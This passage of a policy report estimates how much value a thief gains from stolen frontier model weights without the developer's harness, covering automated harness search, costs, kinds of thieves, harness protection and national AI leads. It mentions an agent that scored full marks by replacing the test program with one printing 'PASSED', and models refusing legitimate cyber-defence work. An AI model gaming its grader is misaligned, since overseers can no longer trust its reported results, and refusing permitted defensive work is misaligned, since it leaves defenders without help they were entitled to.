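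Ben Sghaier and colleagues attribute the ups and downs to changes in the software, but luck probably accounts for much of them. Two runs of the same release disagreed on 12.3% of the tasks. If two runs disagree on a share d of n tasks, and a score is the average of r runs, luck alone gives that score a standard deviation of about

√(d/(2nr))

With d = 0.123, n = 50 and r = 2, this is 2.5 percentage points. The scores of 35 equally good releases would therefore typically span about 10 points, while those in the study spanned 16. Some releases probably did differ in quality, but by less than the gap between the highest and lowest scores.

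The study could also have missed a modest improvement. The model was fairly small, and a stronger one might make better use of new features. Each attempt had a ten-minute limit, which could hurt releases that take more steps. Even so, a thief whose copy of the harness was a few months out of date would probably lose little on ordinary bug fixes.

Qwen Code is also an example of a quick rebuild. Alibaba made it by modifying a copy of Gemini CLI, another company's product harness, to work with its own models. It first released Qwen Code on 1 August 2025, 38 days after Gemini CLI's first release.

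### Automated harness design

An engineer normally improves a harness by watching an agent fail and changing the software. Researchers have begun to automate this work. Two of the best-known systems are Meta-Harness and Agentic Harness Engineering (AHE). Such methods differ in their details, but the basic cycle is:

1. Run the model in its current harness on a set of tasks and save a record of every attempt.
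2. Have a language model read the failures and look for causes that the harness could address.
3. Edit the harness, for example by changing a tool, a prompt or a memory rule.
4. Run the tasks again and keep the edit if it helps.

In the notation used earlier, if H is the current harness and H′ is the edited one, the search replaces H with H′ when

B(M, H′) > B(M, H)

The model M and its weights stay the same throughout.

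Such a search might try changing the harness to stop the agent from finishing until it has run the tests. Dan and colleagues found that, for all three models in their harness experiment, running tests after the last change to the code was associated with roughly double the odds of solving the task. If the relationship is causal, doubling the odds would raise a 90% success rate to about 95%. But agents may also test more when they are already close to a solution, in which case the rule would help less. The fourth step of the cycle would show how much it helps.

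Zhang and colleagues report that AHE raised GPT-5.4's score on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%, which cut failures by about a quarter. They also cite a score of 76.4% for Meta-Harness on the same benchmark, without naming the model. OpenAI's own Terminal-Bench score for GPT-5.4 was 75.1%, according to Cursor's report. If the test conditions were comparable, the starting harness recovered 93% of OpenAI's score and the evolved one 103%. Different time limits or editions of the test could easily account for a few points, so the evolved harness is better read as roughly tied with OpenAI's set-up.

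According to Barbaste and colleagues, AHE started from a harness with only a command line, much like mini-SWE-agent. Most of the improvement came from new tools, long-term memory and middleware (code that runs between the model's steps). Changing the system prompt alone didn't produce this improvement. If this holds for commercial products, a thief without the system prompt may be missing less than its secrecy suggests.

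Some of AHE's gain could be luck, because a search that keeps the highest score also keeps lucky runs. Suppose the benchmark has 89 tasks and two runs differ as often as they did with Qwen Code. A single run's score would then have a standard deviation of 2.6 points from luck alone, and the best of ten useless edits would appear to gain about 4 points. AHE gained 7.3 points, though a longer search could produce a larger false gain. Barbaste and colleagues report that the evolved harness worked with other families of models, which would be unlikely if the edits were useless. A thief could guard against false gains by setting some tasks aside for a final test.

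Engineers can get similar gains by hand, so automation mainly reduces the skilled labour needed. Zhang and colleagues cite work at LangChain that raised a model's Terminal-Bench score from 52.8% to 66.5% by changing the prompt, middleware and checks on the agent's work, while keeping the model the same.

### Could a stolen model write its own harness?

A frontier model could probably write most of its own coding harness. The thief could download mini-SWE-agent, connect it to the stolen model and tell the model to improve the harness. The model could then follow the same cycle as AHE, with the thief's engineers checking the results.

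Each step has some support. A language model did most of the Codex translation, and AHE improved a minimal harness considerably. However, no public experiment seems to have started with only a private model's weights and measured how close the model could get its own harness to the developer's. People also designed AHE's search procedure and chose its tasks, and someone would have to do the same for a stolen model.

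The computing cost looks manageable. Testing 30 edits twice on 89 tasks takes 5,340 attempts, which would cost about $640 at 12 cents per attempt, the average in Zhang and colleagues' harness experiment. Harder tasks or a more expensive model could multiply that cost many times without making it a serious obstacle for someone who can already run a frontier model.

Cheating is a more serious problem, because the search keeps any edit that raises the score. Dan and colleagues showed that SWE-bench Pro's original grading could give full marks to an agent that left the source code untouched and replaced the machine's Python program with one that printed "PASSED". The thief would have to grade the work on a clean machine and read some of the transcripts.

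The method works best for tasks such as programming, where tests can check the result. For a research report or a long conversation, the thief would need ratings from people or a model, and improvements would be slower and less certain.

### Time and missing parts

Nobody has measured how long it takes to rebuild a complete AI product, so the table below combines separate cases. The projects started with different amounts of public code. The last column is an estimate of what a competent team would still lack after a few months.

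| Component | What is public | Fastest documented rebuild | What remains missing (estimate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent loop and basic tools | Source code for Codex, Gemini CLI and mini-SWE-agent, plus an old version of Claude Code | Python version of Codex, with an intensive phase of three days | Little for well-defined coding tasks |
| Coding product adapted to another model family | Source code for several products | Qwen Code, 38 days after the first release of Gemini CLI | Some polish and support for businesses |
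| System prompt and tool definitions | Text bundled with Codex, and Claude Code's local prompts in the leak | No timed case | Instructions added on the developer's servers |
| Compaction | Several open methods and a description of Claude Code's | No timed case | The exact summary format used in training |
| Searchable memory | Code from PRO-LONG and Strands | No timed case | Little, apart from customers' past conversations |
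| Web research agent | Several open-source agents | Hugging Face's copy of Deep Research, about a day for 82% of the original's score | Little with a frontier model and a good search service |
| Model-serving software | Programs such as vLLM | No timed case for a private model | Possibly the chat template and some decoding settings |
| Tuning the harness to the model | Descriptions of AHE and Meta-Harness | No timed case | Some of the fit that comes from training inside the product |
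| Helper models | Open-weight models for speech and images | No timed case | Smooth live voice and precise image editing |
| Cloud features, such as managed code review | Mostly user documentation | No timed case | Convenience more than capability |
| Customers' data and feedback | Almost nothing | None | Nearly all of it |

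## For which thieves would the missing parts matter?

The missing parts would matter most to a company that wants to sell a rival assistant, because its customers would expect the whole product. A state agency, a research laboratory or a group that wants to publish the model needs much less. The table gives rough estimates of what each would have to build, buy or find.

| Component | State agency (cyber operations) | Company selling an assistant | Laboratory (research aid) | Group publishing the model |
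|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat template and serving software | Needs it | Needs it | Needs it | Helpful, but users can work on it |
| Coding harness and searchable memory | Needs both | Needs both | Needs both | Users supply them |
| Web search and licensed content | Some | Needs both | Mainly search | Users supply them |
| Router and prompt caching | Can do without | Needs them to control costs | Can do without a router | Can do without |
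| Voice and image models | Can do without | Needs them | Can do without | Can do without |
| Customers' files and past conversations | Can do without | Would benefit greatly | Can do without | Can do without |
| Classifiers and monitoring | Better off without classifiers | Needs some | Wants a check on the agent's actions | Can do without |

### A state agency with one use in mind

An agency that wants to break into computer systems could run the stolen model in a coding harness and connect it to the agency's own software for scanning networks and analysing programs. Public harnesses perform almost as well as commercial ones on well-defined programming tasks. In an operation that lasts months, the agency could also accept an inefficient harness, as long as it has enough computing power.

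The agency's recovered share would probably exceed 100% of the public product, because the copy comes without the classifiers. Restrictions on cyber work also affect defenders. According to the *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026), a company that an OpenAI model had breached had to use a Chinese model in its investigation because US models refused too much of the work. The agency's share of the version that vetted customers get would be closer to 100%, and might fall below it if the harness were a poor fit for the model.

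A stolen hacking model also loses value as defenders fix the flaws it could have found. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that 21 notable organisations disclosed around 1,500 serious software vulnerabilities in June 2026. This was more than 3.5 times the monthly record before Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview, which can find such flaws by itself. The timing suggests, but doesn't prove, that AI found many of them. Organisations often install fixes late, so the agency would still have targets, but it would gain most by acting soon after the theft.

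### A company selling a rival assistant

A thief who sells the model as a product might recover over 90% of the original product's score on a programming benchmark and still have a poor product. Customers would notice slow voice replies, missing connections to their email and an assistant that knew nothing about their earlier work. A wasteful harness would also add to the seller's costs on every request.

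In a short post, *Why Steal Model Weights?*, Banerjee argues that a thief wouldn't profit from selling public access to a stolen model. A state such as Russia has too few chips and too small an operation to match OpenAI's prices. OpenAI spreads its costs over far more customers and can run the same model more cheaply.

A thief has an advantage over the developer because it has no training costs to recover. Suppose computing accounts for 40% of the developer's price. A thief whose computing costs were 2.5 times as high could match that price and break even. The developer could cut its price, but it would lose revenue from all its customers to get rid of one small competitor. A small illegal service might therefore make money, but a large one would need chips that the thief may not have.

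Lawful competition from companies that host open-weight models is a bigger obstacle. Those companies don't pay for training either, and Epoch AI found that since January 2026 the best open-weight models have lagged the best closed ones by an average of four months. A thief selling access to the best closed model would therefore have a lead of about four months, or less if the missing parts made the stolen version worse. Many customers may not pay much for that. Sam Bresnick, a research fellow at CSET, told Fortune (2026) that companies choose Chinese models because they cost little and engineers can fine-tune the downloaded weights. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) also found that cost, customisation and near-frontier performance were driving adoption. Those buyers have little reason to risk using stolen property.

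Banerjee makes an exception for an unreleased model with an unusually good combination of price and performance. Even then, he expects the developer to release its best model and win on scale, though he concedes that bureaucracy might slow the developer down.

The exception may matter more than he suggests, because developers now hold back some models and governments can suspend others. According to thezvi's *AI #192*, Google announced Gemini 4 Carbon, apparently a large improvement, before anyone outside the company could use it. After the US government suspended access to Fable 5 and Mythos 5 in June, one Chinese laboratory's share price roughly doubled, according to the Office of Senator Schiff. Investors evidently expected customers to look elsewhere. A thief with a copy of either model could have kept selling it during the suspension.

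A thief who sold the weights to another government would not need to build a product. Banerjee thinks a state might pay more than $100 million, but doubts there is a market, because the buyer could wait a few months for a free model.

### A laboratory that wants a research aid

An AI laboratory could use the model to write code, run experiments and read papers. The laboratory already has code, data and engineers, and its own staff would put up with rough software. On programming tasks with good tests, it could probably reach a recovered share above 90% fairly quickly. Its results on long investigations would depend more on how well it rebuilt the product's memory.

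The laboratory would also lack tools that a developer builds only for its own employees. thezvi's *AI #190* describes Scion, which Anthropic uses instead of GitHub to manage its rapidly growing volume of code. A small team built Scion in five months, which is longer than the average lead of closed models over open-weight ones. But a laboratory that produces less code could probably manage with ordinary tools such as GitHub.

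The stolen model might help rebuild internal software. In MirrorCode, a test that Epoch AI developed with METR, models work alone for up to weeks to recreate real programs from scratch. In July 2026, Epoch AI reported a best score of 56%. Newer models may do better, but engineers would still have to finish and check the work.

Banerjee sees the clearest value in stealing an unreleased model that speeds up AI research. He imagines a lagging country stealing an internal OpenAI model that makes research and development five times as fast, and using it to speed up its own work. Such a model seems less remote than it used to. According to thezvi's *AI #193*, Anthropic has warned investors that it may "imminently" meet its own definition of dramatically accelerated progress due to AI.

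A thief with fewer chips would get a smaller benefit, though. Suppose the model makes a share w of research work k times as fast, while the rest, such as waiting for experiments to finish, takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is

1 / (1 − w + w/k)

With w = 60% and k = 5, research goes 1.92 times as fast. If a poor harness cuts k to 4, the speed-up falls to 1.82. If a shortage of chips means that the model can speed up only 40% of the work, the speed-up falls to 1.47, even with the better harness. In this example, the shortage of chips reduces the speed-up much more than the poor harness does.

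The laboratory would learn less from the weights about how to train the next model. Banerjee says that they reveal the architecture and little else, but that a thief might extract trade secrets by prompting the model if the developer trained it on internal documents.

### A group that wants to publish the model

A group that only wants to release the weights needs almost none of the rest of the product. Its users would write harnesses and publish the best ones, so their recovered share would probably start low and then rise. A released copy without its chat template could perform badly for some time, as Kimi K2 did at first with vLLM.

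The 2023 leak of Meta's LLaMA is the main precedent. Neuron Makers, an informal history, describes how a controlled research release became impossible to contain within about a week. Fewer people would probably use a frontier model leaked today, because it needs far more expensive hardware and reputable hosts would refuse to run it. Wealthy companies and governments could still use it, and nobody could withdraw it.

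Banerjee thinks activists are very unlikely to manage such a theft, unless AI makes attacks much easier than defence. He doubts that a government would publish a stolen model, because discovery would damage its relations with other countries. A developer could make discovery more likely by training the model to respond in a particular way to a secret passphrase, and trying the passphrase on any suspicious copy.

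### Thieves who also take the code

So far this report has assumed that the thief takes only one model's weights, which may be unrealistic. Banerjee expects anyone who can steal the weights to have also stolen many of the developer's algorithmic secrets. Defense One's *Spies are targeting US AI labs, experts warn Congress* (2026) reports that former officials expect China to use a range of intelligence techniques against American AI companies. A spy on the staff, or an intruder who spends months inside a network, could get access to much more than the weights.

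Recent incidents support this view up to a point. Employees told The Indian Express (*OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years*) that anyone with access to OpenAI's code could see the technical details behind many of its projects. In October, US prosecutors charged an OpenAI engineer with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. He also allegedly used an internal AI tool to find documents about executives' travel. That month, security testers reached Anthropic's internal Slack messages through flaws in other companies' software, according to thezvi.

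At Fireworks AI, which runs models for other companies, intruders used internal credentials to get into customer accounts. UNN's *Nvidia-backed startup Fireworks AI hacked for the second time in several weeks* reports that in some cases they reached confidential data, datasets and partly built models together. This is the closest of these incidents to a combined theft, although it didn't involve a frontier developer's own servers. The OpenAI and Anthropic cases concern code and documents, which are usually easier to reach than weights, so we can't infer from them how often someone who stole weights would also get the code and documents.

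Where the theft happens probably matters. A machine that serves the model to customers needs the chat template and decoding settings, so a thief who copied its whole disk could avoid the faults that hosts of Kimi K2 ran into. A thief who copied a backup of the weights might get neither the template nor the settings.

Stealing the code for a released model would mainly save time, since competent engineers could rebuild most of a coding harness themselves. If the model were unreleased, the thief might be unable to run it without the code. Working out the calculations from the weights alone could take many months if the architecture were new and unpublished. Even complete source code wouldn't include the helper models' weights, the search index or customers' files, which a company using the stolen model to sell an assistant would still need.

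### Protecting the harness

The harness can also leak without the weights, as Claude Code's did. Gundlach and colleagues argue that a harness may deserve as much protection as the model, depending on how closely the developer has tuned the two to each other.

Suppose a model scores 50% in a public harness and 60% in its developer's own. If all ten extra points come from how closely the model and the developer's harness fit each other, someone who steals only the weights doesn't get those points, and a rival who copies only the harness gains nothing. If the points come from tools that help every model, a leak of the harness could add ten points to many rival models at once. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2023 estimate by Davidson and others that one harness, LATS, improved results as much as a tenfold increase in pretraining compute.

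The harness that AHE evolved also helped other families of models, but Opus 4.5's large gain in Anthropic's agent kit seems to have come partly from the fit between the model and the kit. A weight thief would benefit from a leaked harness whether or not it helps other models, because the stolen model is the one the harness was built for.

Gundlach and colleagues propose making harnesses depend on outside tools or services that only AI laboratories and legitimate organisations can use, so that a copied harness would be incomplete. For coding products this could protect only some of the software, because the part that edits files and runs tests does so on the customer's machine. Customers can study that part and record the messages it exchanges with the developer's servers.

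The developer could keep other parts on its servers, such as compaction or a trained reviewer. But a rival could replace ordinary compaction with an open method, so this would work best for parts that have their own weights or private data. Keeping them there would also make customers more dependent on a connection to the developer, and some would object to sending more of their code to outside servers.

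The extra protection is weaker against someone who has stolen the weights. The developer runs both the model and the hidden services on its own servers, so an intruder who reaches the weights may be closer to those services than any customer. The services can also have flaws. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw in OpenAI's compaction process that let researchers move reasoning between models. This could have made it cheaper to train a rival.

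### How fast a stolen copy ages

A thief could spend months rebuilding the product, only to find that the developer had replaced it. If M₀ is the stolen model and Mₜ is the developer's model t months later, the thief's share of the current product is

B(M₀, H_thief) / B(Mₜ, H_product)

A thief can raise the numerator of this fraction by improving the harness, but a new model can suddenly raise the denominator. On ARC-AGI-3, for example, a thief with GPT-5.6 Sol would have had only 12% of Astra's score, even if both models ran in the Standard harness. The fraction changes less on most tests. On Humanity's Last Exam with tools, GPT-5.5's score was still about 80% of Fable 5.1's.

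Leading models now lose first place quickly. GPT-4 topped the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, for about a year after March 2023. Epoch AI found that the second-longest lead, by OpenAI's o1, lasted a little over three months. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the lead changed hands 17 times after February 2024 and that models held it for a median of about seven weeks.

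The four-month lag of open-weight models is a better guide to a stolen model's useful life than seven weeks, because a model that drops to second place can still be excellent. After about four months, a thief who stole the best closed model could expect to download something comparable for free. Time spent rebuilding matters most to a seller, who has the most to rebuild before launch. A laboratory can start using the model within weeks and keeps any research it completes before the model falls behind.

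A thief can also train the copy further, as Cursor did with the open-weight model Kimi K2.5, but keeping up with a leading developer this way would require much more computing and research than running the model.

### Could one theft erase the US lead?

On 30 September 2026, Representative Ro Khanna, the senior Democrat on the House committee on China, wrote to OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and SpaceXAI. He warned that China could wipe out the US lead in AI with a click by stealing an advanced model's weights (Alper, *Un responsable démocrate de premier plan demande aux entreprises spécialisées dans l'IA*, a Reuters report in translation). Khanna asked the companies for data on known theft attempts and on their defences. Alper notes that OpenAI and Anthropic have reported many cases of Chinese companies training on their models' outputs, but that few cases of weight theft are known.

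Taken literally, the warning could plausibly be true for a short time. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. If China stole the best American model and ran it well, the gap would close almost at once, then reopen as American developers improved their models.

In the simplest case, the theft doesn't affect Chinese research. If the usual lead is L months, the lead t months after the theft is whichever is smaller, t or L. Over a period of T months, with T at least as long as L, the average lead is

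L − L²/(2T)

With L = 7 and T = 12, one theft would cut the average lead over the following year from seven months to about five, a loss of less than a third. The full seven-month lead would be back by month seven. A thief who kept access and copied each new model would do much more damage. With a new theft every two months, the lead would average about one month.

These figures measure the best available model, not how widely a country can use it. China would also need enough chips to run the stolen model for many users, and software that makes good use of the model's abilities. Neither is likely to be a large obstacle for a few government or research projects.

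The simple case probably understates the lasting effect of a theft, because Chinese laboratories could use the stolen model to train their own. The House Homeland Security Committee found that much of China's apparent progress already depends on capabilities extracted from American models. A private copy would make extraction easier, since the thief could read all the model's reasoning and generate unlimited examples without the developer noticing.

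Khanna's warning is strongest for a model that greatly accelerates AI research. If only American laboratories had it, their lead would keep growing. For example, if they made five months' worth of progress, at the old pace, each month while Chinese laboratories made one, their lead would grow by four months' worth every month. A theft could prevent much of that growth, even if China's harness were slightly worse. It wouldn't by itself put China ahead, because the American laboratories would still have the same model and probably more chips to run it on.
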